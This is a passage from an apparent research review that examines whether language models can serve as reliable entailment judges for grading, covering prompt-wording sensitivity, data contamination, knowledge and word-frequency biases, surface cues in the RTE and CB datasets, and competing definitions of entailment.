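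> |log p(answer given h₁) − log p(answer given h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the model brought the two vectors together, the right-hand side would shrink towards zero and the prompts would have to give nearly the same answer. Liu and Chu show that an image classifier does something like this, moving the vectors for pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers. Language models move the two vectors apart instead. In Llama 3.2 3B, they started almost identical and ended about 70 units apart.

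A large upper limit allows the probabilities to differ without making them differ. But when Liu and Chu forced the two vectors to be equal at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell, which supports their explanation. They also ran 500 questions through 12 templates, and the choice of template typically changed the model's raw output scores more than the choice of question did. Most of their data was multiple choice, and their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

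### Good scores with wrong instructions

Webson and Pavlick tested indifference on RTE. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories:

- Instructive templates describe the task properly, for example "Are we justified in saying" followed by the hypothesis.
- Moderately misleading templates describe a related task, such as whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise.
- Extremely misleading templates describe an unrelated task, such as whether the text is sports news.
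- Irrelevant templates put a stray sentence between the two texts, for example one about boiling bonito flakes for stock.
- Null templates contain only the premise and the hypothesis.

A model that treats the template as an instruction should do well with instructive templates and badly with the rest. Most of the experiments first gave the models a few labelled pairs, because without them only the instruction-tuned T0 models did much better than chance. With these pairs, models learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. They did much worse with null templates, so the extra text helped even when it was irrelevant to the task.

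The clearest zero-shot result comes from T0++, the T0 model with the most training data. It scored 78% on RTE both with "Are we justified in saying" and with "Is that grammatically correct?" as the question between the two texts. Nearly all RTE texts are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ was evidently doing something close to NLI despite the instruction, which shows that a high score is possible without the right instruction. Instructions still affected its accuracy in general, since on average it did better with instructive templates than with any other category. It was the only model to do so with no examples.

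In a second experiment, Webson and Pavlick kept the template fixed and changed the target words. Some pairs meant roughly the same as "yes" and "no", such as "true" and "false". Others were arbitrary, such as "cat" for entailment and "dog" for not entailment. They also tested a reversed pair, with "no" for entailment and "yes" for not entailment. Models learned fastest with "yes" and "no". After 32 labelled examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, was 22 points higher with "yes" and "no" than with the reversed pair.

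This is partly reassuring, because the models were at least sensitive to what the answer words mean. But they learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", which should have been just as good as "yes" and "no". The answer words also mattered more than the instruction, since T0 often did far better with a misleading template and "yes" and "no" than with a proper instruction and "cat" and "dog". Replacing "yes" and "no" with "supported" and "unsupported" in a grading prompt may therefore change its accuracy, so it needs testing like any other change.

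The last row of the table from Leidinger and colleagues supports the same conclusion for CB. OPT-IML 30b scored 79.2% on CB with no instruction, about as high as with any kind of instruction they tried. They say they added a line to every prompt listing the permitted answers, so the model may still have seen that line. LLaMA did slightly better with no instruction than with any category of instruction. A high CB score from these models is therefore almost no evidence of whether they can follow a description of the task. The items may also contain cues that reveal the label, which is a separate problem from the prompt.

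On RTE, the same OPT-IML model's accuracy fell from around 70% with an instruction to 41.2% without one. That is well below chance on 500 items, and reversing all its answers would have given 58.8%. The way it answered without an instruction worked on CB but gave mostly wrong answers on RTE, so testing the effect of removing the instruction on one data set doesn't show what the effect will be on the other.

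#### What people do with the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant and misleading prompts. T0++ scored 72% on RTE when its only "instruction" was a remark about Middle English losing its inflections, and they thought it hard to imagine a person matching that. Two years later, they and two colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They gave crowdworkers lightly edited versions of the templates, and gave the same items to T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

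Each participant answered one test item, without practice or feedback, and then four control items. For the misleading templates, the researchers picked pairs for which following the instruction and judging entailment give opposite answers. In one pair, the premise is that male rabbits are called bucks and females are called does, and the hypothesis is that a female rabbit is called a buck. The instruction is to say whether the two texts share a lot of words. Someone who follows it answers "yes", while someone who judges entailment answers "no".

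When the templates were irrelevant, people still judged entailment. On the Middle English prompt, 79% of their answers matched the NLI labels, compared with 67% to 83% for the models. A model that defaults to NLI when the prompt gives it no task is therefore behaving as a person would, and Webson and colleagues withdrew that part of the earlier criticism.

People and most of the models still responded differently to the misleading templates. People did the task in the instruction, while T0++ and Flan-T5, and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5, tended to judge entailment whatever the instruction was. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt. When asked whether the hypothesis had the same meaning as the premise, people answered that question every time, while GPT-4 and T0++ gave the entailment answer every time.

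There were only five pairs for each misleading instruction, so the result for any one prompt is weak evidence, but this one closely resembles a real grading problem. In the museum example from earlier, suppose the reference answer is "March 2019, after four years of repairs" and the answer to be graded is "2019". The reference entails the answer, but the two don't mean the same thing. A teacher who asks for the full answer needs a judge that will fail "2019". RTE can't test for this because its criterion never changes. The design used by Webson and colleagues can, by including items for which the criterion and plain entailment give opposite verdicts and checking which one the judge follows.

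### Whether the scoring method is to blame

Much of the evidence for instability comes from rank classification. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the variation comes from the scoring rather than the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates each. They scored the answers conventionally, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options or matching the answer's text by rule, and also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether each answer matched the reference.

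Using the model as judge sometimes greatly reduced the variation between templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

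One template shows how rank classification could go this wrong. It tells the model to reply with "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first word may reveal little about which option it would choose.

This argument could explain a good part of the older results on RTE and CB. The FLAN team and Leidinger and colleagues both used rank classification, although they listed the permitted answers in their prompts to reduce the problem. Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, and Llama-2's standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when a model scored the answers. They didn't test any NLI data sets, however, so we can only guess how much of FLAN's 14.7-point spread would have disappeared. Careful scoring rules can also give stable results. On mathematics problems,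 a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's.

The proposed remedy makes the other models look stable by using a language model to score their answers. This scorer decides whether two answers are equivalent, which is very nearly the job of an entailment judge. Its verdicts therefore can't establish that such judges are reliable unless there is independent evidence that the verdicts are correct.

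Hua and colleagues checked the judge against people. Three students marked 600 answers for each benchmark, from 50 questions with 12 templates each. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the students' majority vote was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Many of these answers were easy to mark, though, because matching a multiple-choice answer to the key takes little judgment. On NarrativeQA, where the answers are short free-text replies to questions about stories, kappa was 0.67. The students agreed with one another about equally well (0.69 on a related measure), so the judge was roughly as good as a person at a task on which people often differ. NarrativeQA is probably the most similar of the six benchmarks to checking an answer against a source.

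According to the students' marks, all 12 templates led to the same result, right or wrong, for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. This happened for 7 of the 50 questions even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved. The changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but they matter to anyone who needs a verdict on one particular answer.

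The way answers are scored doesn't explain much of a model's insensitivity to what the prompt asks. When T0++ gives entailment answers to a question about grammar, the scorer isn't missing a correct answer in another form, because "yes" and "no" are the natural replies to both questions.

### Rewording the judge's own instructions

If a judge is used to compensate for the instability of other models' scores, its own stability has to be measured too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) set out to measure this in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges 880 items from existing data sets with human labels, each under two instructions with the same meaning. One pair, for factual accuracy, was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

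A judge may also give different answers to exactly the same prompt, because of randomness in how the model runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore sent each prompt twice and used the difference

> ΔJSS = (agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between identical prompts)

as their measure. A negative value means that rewording changes verdicts more often than repetition does. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same verdict on all 250 factual items when the prompt was repeated, and on 95.6% of them when it was reworded, so its ΔJSS was −0.044. For tasks with two possible answers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong whenever they differ. Haiku's 11 changed verdicts therefore guarantee an average error rate of at least 2.2% over the two wordings, whatever the labels are.

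Averaged over judges, the results were:

| Task | Answer | Mean ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | yes or no | −0.057 |
| Which response people preferred | A or B | −0.045 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | −0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues set 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. They tested whether the losses exceeded this, treating each company's models as a cluster because models from one company tend to share weaknesses. Only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded it. Reducing the five-point coherence ratings to high and low cut the loss by more than half, to 0.074. A grader should therefore be considerably more stable when answering a yes-or-no question about whether a text is supported than when rating how well supported it is.

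These figures may overstate how consistent a judge is in everyday use. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero, the setting that makes answers most repeatable. When Haiku ran through an agent program that gave it items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself on identical factual prompts dropped from 100% to 91%. Changing the wording then added only one more percentage point of disagreement, because the judge was already so inconsistent.

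JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, and its factual items have no source text, so the judge relies on what it knows instead of comparing two texts. The paired instructions are all published, but nobody outside the project checked that they mean the same thing. Anyone who compares wordings of a grading prompt can mix up what the answers mean. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of JudgeSense partly because "yes" in one template meant that the text contained errors, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself.

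### A recent model and one contract clause

A rare prompt can fail badly even when the average loss is only a few points. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes one from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The task is to say whether a contract clause is a covenant not to sue, meaning a promise not to bring certain claims. With the benchmark's own prompt, which includes a few solved examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" for almost all of the 154 clauses and got 83 right (53.9%).

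They then removed the solved examples and kept only the rule, the clause and a request to answer yes or no. GPT-5.4 got 143 right, or 92.9%, and said "yes" to 45.5% of the clauses, close to the true share of about half. The model could already do the task, but the standard prompt had biased its answers. The invented example with "N/A" showed the same kind of bias, and GPT-5.4 was released years after calibration was proposed. Solved examples lowered accuracy here, although they had made FLAN's results on CB more stable.

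Two Claude models scored 96% and 97% with the same prompt that brought GPT-5.4 down to 54%. The gap is more than 40 points with that prompt but only about 4 with the plain one. GPT-5.4 also scored only 36.4% and 50.7% on two tasks from ContractNLI, a set of NLI problems about contracts, but Simpson and colleagues tried the plain prompt only on the covenant task. Their company sells a rule-based system that competes with language models, so they stood to gain from a low score for GPT-5.4. To their credit, they looked for the cause and published the better result.

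A measured accuracy can also go out of date even if the user keeps the same prompt and model name. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7 of 68 scenarios based on an invented law for certifying spacecraft, and failed them again in all 70 repeat runs. In April, its error rate under the same model name was down to 1.5%.

### Whether the accuracy is stable

Step 1 of the argument requires that different but equally sensible templates give about the same accuracy. This is false for older models such as FLAN and OPT. Qin and colleagues don't report how much ChatGPT's scores varied across the prompts they tried, so its scores may depend on the prompt as much as the older models' scores do, or hardly at all.

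The results from Hua and colleagues and from JudgeSense together suggest that newer models are probably much less sensitive to prompt wording on average, at least when they can answer freely and the question has a yes-or-no answer. A single published accuracy is still not safe to rely on, because GPT-5.4 lost 39 points on a standard prompt that did not hurt competing models, and none of the 2026 studies used RTE or CB. It indicates stability only when it comes with the mean and spread over a good range of templates, as Leidinger and colleagues recommend.

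Users can test how much wording affects a particular judge without labeled data. They can run the grading prompt in five or ten wordings over a few hundred items and count how often the verdicts change. They can also compare the share of "yes" answers under each wording. A judge that approves 99% of the clauses under one wording and 45% under another has a problem, whichever clauses are actually entailed.

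## Whether correct labels come from comparing the two texts

A model can label a pair correctly without comparing its two texts. For example, the pair about weapons in Iraq has the label "not entailment". The pair and its label might have been in the model's training data. The model might instead have learned from other text that nobody found such weapons, and reject the hypothesis whatever the premise is. Or it might have learned that a premise beginning with "No" usually goes with a negative label.

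Changing the item helps to tell these explanations apart. If the premise becomes "Inspectors found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq on Tuesday", the correct label becomes "entailment". A model that relies on recall or on its knowledge of Iraq will tend to keep answering "no". A model that relies on the opening "No" will correctly switch to "yes", but only because that word is gone. Researchers therefore look for such cues by measuring how well a simple rule does, or a classifier given only one of the two texts. To detect recall, they use items newer than the model's training data.

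### Recalling the items or the task

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish two ways in which training data can spoil a zero-shot test. One is that the data contain the test items with their labels, which the model could then recall. The other is what they call task contamination, where the data contain other solved examples of the task, such as RTE's training pairs. A model trained on such examples isn't really zero-shot, but it may still compare the two texts, and may even have learned to do so from the examples.

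Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification data sets. Models beat the baseline of always giving the most common label more often on data sets released before the models' training data was collected than on later ones. Li and Flanigan found no sign that examples had leaked in 51 combinations of a model and a later data set, and the model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these.

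RTE and CB both count as older than the training data of all 12 models, so neither allows a before-and-after comparison. The closest newer test is NLI4Wills, from 2022, which asks whether a statement in a will is valid given a law and a set of circumstances. These are the zero-shot accuracies of the OpenAI models:

| Model | RTE (%) | CB (%) | NLI4Wills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 52.7 | 50.0 | 55.7 |
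| GPT-3 (davinci) | 29.6 | 35.7 | 17.6 |
| text-davinci-001 | 57.4 | 75.0 | 23.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 83.8 | 76.8 | 33.7 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 72.6 | 75.0 | 41.6 |

The contrast could have causes other than contamination. Applying a statute to a will is a different and probably harder task than checking a sentence of news. Some of the low scores come from answers in the wrong format. The original GPT-3 got 0.3% on a sentiment test with two labels, which is only possible if it hardly ever gave either label. Li and Flanigan checked that the newer data sets weren't harder for models trained on labelled examples, but those models learn the answer format from the examples, so the check doesn't rule out a format problem for models without that training.

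Their more direct tests are also inconclusive for RTE and CB. They searched the data used to fine-tune Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models based on LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 solved RTE examples, and Vicuna was 10.6 points more accurate than LLaMA on RTE. But neither model's data contained any CB examples, and on CB Alpaca was 9.8 points more accurate than LLaMA while Vicuna was 23.2 points less accurate. Fine-tuning can evidently change accuracy by this much without any leaked examples.

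They also prompted each model to generate training examples for each data set. Every GPT-3 version from text-davinci-001 onwards could do this for both RTE and CB. But the prompt named the labels and the parts of an item, and the output didn't have to match a real item, so a model trained only on descriptions of the task could have passed. No model passed for NLI4Wills, though, so a description wasn't always enough. The RTE and CB results are fair evidence that the models' training data covered the tasks, but they don't show that the models had memorised any answers.

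Wang and colleagues printed the Dana Reeve pair with its label, and Li and Flanigan printed it again in their appendix, so the training data of a model trained on research papers probably includes it. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so we don't know how many of the other 276 validation pairs any of its models saw with their labels during training.

Wei and colleagues could search FLAN's pretraining text. They compared FLAN's accuracy on whole test sets with its accuracy on the items that shared no long run of words with that text, and found that overlap had no substantial effect. Although such a search can miss reworded copies, it is better evidence than exists for ChatGPT and suggests that recall contributed little to FLAN's scores.

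### Judging the hypothesis by what the model knows

*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) includes a shortened pair from the third RTE competition that shows why world knowledge is a problem for a judge. The premise is "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany," and the hypothesis is "Boris Becker is a Wimbledon champion." The hypothesis is true, since Becker won Wimbledon three times, but the label is negative because the premise mentions no titles.

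Suppose a briefing states that Becker won Wimbledon and cites a page that contains only the premise. A judge that compares the texts will reject the citation, but one that considers only whether the claim is true will accept it, and will keep accepting bad citations for well-known claims. The user can test for this by replacing Becker with an invented player from Sweden in both texts. The verdict should stay the same, because the relation between the texts has not changed.

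McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, ran tests of this kind on LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and PaLM 540B. Their main dataset was Levy/Holt, which contains short premise-hypothesis pairs that name the same two things but differ in the verb phrase. They used only the pairs where entailment holds in one direction. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails that geysers are found there, but not the other way round. The prompts included four solved examples because, without them, LLaMA and PaLM performed close to chance and GPT-3.5 did much worse than it did with them.

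First they asked each model whether the hypothesis by itself was true, false or unknown. They call a hypothesis "attested" if the model answered "true". Then they replaced the verb phrase of each premise with a random one that still made sense. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. Almost every "entailment" answer to the altered pairs is therefore an error. These are the shares of pairs that GPT-3.5 judged entailed:

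| | Hypothesis attested (%) | Hypothesis not attested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original premise | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| Random premise | 41.3 | 18.8 |

When the original premise was replaced with a random one, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to wrongly label the pair as entailment if it already treated the hypothesis as true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. In a manual check, 9.6% of the altered pairs were still entailed by accident, so some of the apparent errors were correct. But those pairs would have to be split very unevenly between hypotheses the model treated as true and the rest to produce the whole difference.

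The same figures show that GPT-3.5 used the premise as well as what it had learned in training. Replacing the premise lowered the share of "entailment" answers by 36 points for attested hypotheses and 45 points for the others, while whether the hypothesis was attested changed the share by 14 to 23 points.

When McKenna and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true, the two error rates in the bottom row fell only to 39.0% and 17.6%. Adding a line such as "use only the source" to a grading prompt would probably not have stopped the truth of the statements from affecting its answers.

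To measure how the bias affects performance, they split two test sets, Levy/Holt and RTE-1 (from the first RTE competition), by whether the model's belief about the hypothesis agreed with the correct label. The Becker pair would be in the "disagrees" group, because its hypothesis is true but its label is negative. Their score measures how well the model's confidence separates entailed pairs from the rest, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation.

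| Model | Levy/Holt, belief agrees with label | Levy/Holt, belief disagrees | RTE-1, belief agrees with label | RTE-1, belief disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

This way of splitting the data magnifies the bias, because favouring believed hypotheses helps on every pair in one group and hurts on every pair in the other. Even so, a fall from 85 to 11 is very large. The effect is smaller on RTE-1, where PaLM lost less than 4 points. RTE premises are longer and more specific than those in Levy/Holt, which may give a model more information to use.

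The group sizes also show how accurate a model could be on RTE-1 using knowledge alone. GPT-3.5's belief about the hypothesis agreed with the label for 447 of the 800 pairs, LLaMA's for 479, and PaLM's for 480. A model that ignored the premise and reported only whether it believed the hypothesis would therefore score between 56% and 60%. Accuracies of 80% or more on RTE can't come from such beliefs alone.

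#### Unfamiliar names and common words

McKenna and colleagues also changed the names and kept the verb phrases. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other exporter and product. With the original names, GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailed Levy/Holt pairs. With placeholders such as "location X" it recognised 75.7%, and with other well-known names only 55.3%. The fall on RTE-1 was smaller, from 96.5% to 80.5%. A model with this weakness, if used to judge entailment, would reject many well-supported sentences because their content was unfamiliar.

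Word frequency had a separate effect on the models' answers. Entailment often runs from a specific word to a more general one, as from "sprint" to "run", and general words are usually more common. A model can use this correlation by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb phrase. When McKenna and colleagues used random premises and placeholder names, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to predict entailment in pairs that fit this pattern as in pairs that didn't.

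On Levy/Holt, the frequency rule gives the right label for 972 of the 1,192 pairs with a clear difference in frequency, or 82%. On RTE-1, it gives the right label for 286 of 533, or 54%, which is little better than chance. So this shortcut can't explain much of a good RTE score either.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the same pattern in several NLI datasets, but it was again weak in RTE. In RTE's entailed pairs, the hypothesis verbs were on average only about 2% more frequent than the premise verbs, whereas in Levy/Holt they were more than twice as frequent.

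They then tested newer models on the Levy/Holt pairs that fit the pattern and on those that go against it. LLaMA-3 70B scored 84.3 on the first group and 70.6 on the second, where guessing scores 50. Training on more NLI data raised the smaller LLaMA-3 8B from 74.0 to 85.2 on pairs that fit, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on the others. The gap before training might only mean that pairs that go against the pattern are harder, but it is harder to explain in that way why training helped almost only on the pairs that fit.

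*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a remedy for attestation bias that resembles the test with the invented tennis player. The model reasons about alternative versions of the pair as well as the original, and the paper reports better overall performance and less bias. The paper also argues that the bias does harm only when the premise isn't itself attested. That may be true as a statistical tendency, but it is wrong for the cases that matter most when judging entailment. Both statements about Becker are true and familiar, and a model that answers from what it already knows will still get the pair wrong.

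### Surface cues in RTE and CB

If a classifier can predict the label from the hypothesis alone, a high score on the data set doesn't show that a model used the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) checked ten NLI data sets for this problem and recommended checking every new one. The best-known failure is SNLI, a large set for which crowdworkers wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory sentence for each photo caption. The paper reports that a hypothesis-only model was twice as accurate on SNLI as always guessing the most common label. The model had learned the workers' habits, such as using negation to write a contradiction.

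RTE should be less exposed to this, because its hypotheses came largely from search queries, system output and news sentences. The test of the models' beliefs on RTE-1 also used only the hypotheses, though without training, and gave only 56% to 60%. RTE does have other cues. Poliak cites two analyses that found sentence structure alone to be a strong signal in some of the RTE sets. A comparison that treated each text as an unordered bag of words found the second competition's pairs about 4% easier than the first's, and the third's about 9% easier.

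People who build their own test for a judge can easily recreate the SNLI problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models wrote new hypotheses for part of SNLI, and classifiers that saw only the hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of them correctly. A team that asks a model to write supported and unsupported claims about its documents may therefore get a test that a judge could pass without reading the documents.

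CB avoids this, since its hypotheses are clauses copied from the premises. Jiang and de Marneffe looked for words in the hypotheses that would give the label away and found none. The cues in CB are in the premises, and they are strong enough for five rules to do most of the work:

1. If the clause is under a modal such as "might", answer entailment.
2. If the speaker says "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe", answer contradiction.
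3. If the verb is factive, meaning that it normally implies the truth of its clause, as "know" and "notice" do, answer entailment.
4. If the verb is negated, answer contradiction.
5. Otherwise, answer neutral.

These rules got 203 of the 250 test items right, or 81.2%. That is well above T0's zero-shot score and only about 3 points below the best FLAN and GPT-3.5 scores, although those come from the 56 validation items. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Jiang and de Marneffe based the rules on CB's training data. But ChatGPT's score doesn't clearly beat the five rules, since its interval includes 81%.

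The rules use evidence about what a sentence means, unlike a classifier that exploits accidental patterns in SNLI. For example, "I don't think it's raining" suggests that the speaker believes it isn't. Other patterns in CB are accidents of where the text came from. About 80% of the contradictions in the training set are from telephone conversations, so even "uh" is a sign of contradiction.

Jiang and de Marneffe also trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on CB and a larger NLI set. It reached 91.2% accuracy, but its average F1 was 89.4% on the items the rules got right and 68.5% on the other 47. In one item that both got wrong, the narrator complains that people pretend he is Franz Kafka and adds, "Maybe they really thought I was Franz Kafka." Both labeled it entailment, the rules because it contains a modal, but the narrator clearly isn't Kafka.

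Jiang and de Marneffe then tested whether BERT's internal vectors encoded which verbs were factive and whether the clause was under negation, a modal, a question or an "if". After BERT was trained on NLI, classifiers could not predict either from those vectors, and they concluded that BERT was using other statistical clues. The classifiers used only the vector for a special token at the start of the input, so other vectors may have contained the information.

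CB also can't show whether a model used as a judge checks that the hypothesis matches something in the premise, because CB's hypotheses always match a clause there. The model only has to work out the speaker's attitude to that clause. If the hypothesis about foreign takeovers in Japan were changed to "Japan is raising interest rates", the right label would be neutral, but a model that reacted only to "doesn't suggest" would still answer contradiction.

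### Tests with embedding verbs

CB is about how a verb affects the clause it introduces, and a model that understands this should do well on simpler sentences of the same kind. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" entails that something hit a light post, because "realized" is a presupposition trigger, a word that treats the clause as true. "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not entail this, because "suspect", like "hope" and "think", is non-factive, which means it can be used whether or not the clause is true.

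Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, put 100 plain sentences into 23 contexts of each kind and asked whether the "someone" or "something" version followed. They also tested adverbs such as "allegedly" and "reportedly", with the same sentence minus the adverb as the hypothesis. All the prompts were zero-shot. The table gives the share of pairs judged entailed:

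| | Plain sentence (%) | After a presupposition trigger (%) | After a non-factive verb (%) | With an adverb of uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.0 | 65.4 | 51.0 | 77.6 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 53.0 | 72.3 | 56.7 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31.0 | 32.0 | 29.7 | 89.9 |

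GPT-4 was perfect on the entailed pairs and almost always wrong when the speaker only hoped or suspected something. Averaging accuracy over the two kinds of context would hide this difference. The adverb results are the most worrying for using GPT-4 as a judge. Changing "he allegedly took the money" to "he took the money" in a summary is a serious error, and GPT-4 accepted 61% of such changes.

GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did well on CB but badly in this study, so a good CB score doesn't show that a model understands embedding verbs in general. CB doesn't include plain statements such as "I think she left". The prompt may account for some of the errors, since the OpenAI models scored only 71% on SNLI with it, though two rewordings didn't help ChatGPT much. Some readers might also dispute the label, saying that "I think she left" makes it likely that she did, but the people in this study answered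 "neutral".

Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step mostly replaced one bias with another. It found entailment less often after both kinds of verb, including those that should preserve it. In a sample of its explanations, 23.6% of the answers were right for a wrong reason, so a correct answer from a model of that generation did not guarantee sound reasoning.

### Evidence that models do compare

People most often suspect that models rely on word overlap. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that language models tend to answer "entailment" when the two texts share most of their words, because this is usually right in NLI training data. HANS, an adversarial test set from 2019, consists of pairs for which that answer is often wrong. For instance, "The nurse near the lawyer sneezed" contains the words "the lawyer sneezed" in order but doesn't entail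 that the lawyer sneezed.

ChatGPT does not seem to mistake overlap between the two texts for entailment. Basmov and colleagues tested it on part of HANS and found that overlap did not significantly bias it towards answering "entailment". Its CB score also suggests this, because a model that equated overlap with entailment would answer "entailment" almost every time and score about 41%, whereas ChatGPT scored 89%.

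A different kind of evidence comes from models that received no instruction. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, calculated a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. With x for the premise and y for the hypothesis, it is approximately:

> log p(y given x) − log p(y given y)

The first term measures how predictable the hypothesis is after the premise, and the second measures how predictable it is after itself. Merrill and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses tended to get higher scores on RTE and three other NLI sets. Theory predicts the opposite, because people who avoid repeating what they have already implied should be unlikely to follow a sentence with one it entails. The score separated entailed hypotheses from the rest better than chance and better than a baseline that used only length, and it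 generally worked better with stronger models.

This shows that the models' predictions carry information about how the two texts relate. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is also easier to predict, and a length baseline doesn't control for that. The pattern also held for pairs built to test passives and quantifiers, but it reversed for sentences with "and" and "or".

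High accuracy from the hypothesis alone doesn't prove that a model ignores the premise when given both texts. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* cites 2022 work by Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that NLI models can score well without the premise but still use it when they have it. The figures for GPT-3.5 with random premises are consistent with this finding.

### Older models and current ones

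For the models of 2020 to 2023, step 2 holds better on RTE than on CB. World knowledge alone gets a model to about 60% on RTE-1 and word frequency to about 54%, so the better models must have used the premise, unless they had memorised many labels. But these models were least reliable when the premise didn't support a familiar claim, which is when a judge is most needed. On CB, scores in the low eighties are hardly evidence that a model compares the two texts, because five rules about the premise do as well.

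The case against current models rests mostly on old experiments. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that language models handle NLI by matching patterns and that their accuracy drops quickly on unfamiliar material. The studies he cites tested BERT in 2019 and 2021, and Llama 2 and Mistral in 2024. RoBERTa did best in the 2024 study, and its score fell by only about 2 points when it was moved to a different branch of computer science, which is not the quick drop Lappin describes. Cheng and colleagues tested nothing newer than LLaMA-3 and a small DeepSeek model.

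The problem persisted after GPT-3.5. McKenna and colleagues found that GPT-4 also performed substantially worse on pairs that went against either of their two biases. In an encouraging result from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got most of the spacecraft scenarios from Simpson and colleagues right. The law in those scenarios was invented, so no model could have known it beforehand, and Claude must have worked from the text it received. The scenarios don't test the harder case for a judge, which is a real subject on which the model's knowledge conflicts with the source.

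The biases are probably much weaker in the leading models of 2026, but accuracy on RTE or CB can't confirm this, because neither set separates the pairs where a model's knowledge helps from those where it misleads. A few hundred pairs like the one about Becker, each with a second version that uses an invented name, would test this directly.

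## Whether the labelled relation is the one a grader needs

A model can compare a premise and hypothesis carefully and still give a grader wrong verdicts if it detects a different relation from the one the grader needs. People use words such as "supports", "implies" and "means the same as" for at least five different relations, and a pair of texts can satisfy one but not another.

### Five relations

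A premise strictly implies a hypothesis, or entails it in the logician's sense, if the premise can't be true while the hypothesis is false. Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* that this definition is a poor match for how people ordinarily read. A self-contradictory premise can never be true, so it strictly implies everything, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas. But "There are Algerians in Paris" doesn't strictly imply that there are Algerians in France, because Paris could come to belong to another country.

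RTE's relation is looser and covers whatever a typical reader would infer is most likely true. Korman and colleagues think this is close to right but too broad. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer that they are reading something, and anyone who reads "All your base are belong to us" would infer that the author isn't a native speaker, but neither inference comes from what the sentence means. Their definition instead requires that a typical reader "would be justified in inferring" what the hypothesis means from what the premise means.

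A grader needs to know whether an inference is justified, not only whether people would make it. Many people who read that coffee drinkers live longer will infer that coffee lengthens life. Under RTE's wording, that inference is an entailment if enough readers make it, but someone checking a health article should reject it.

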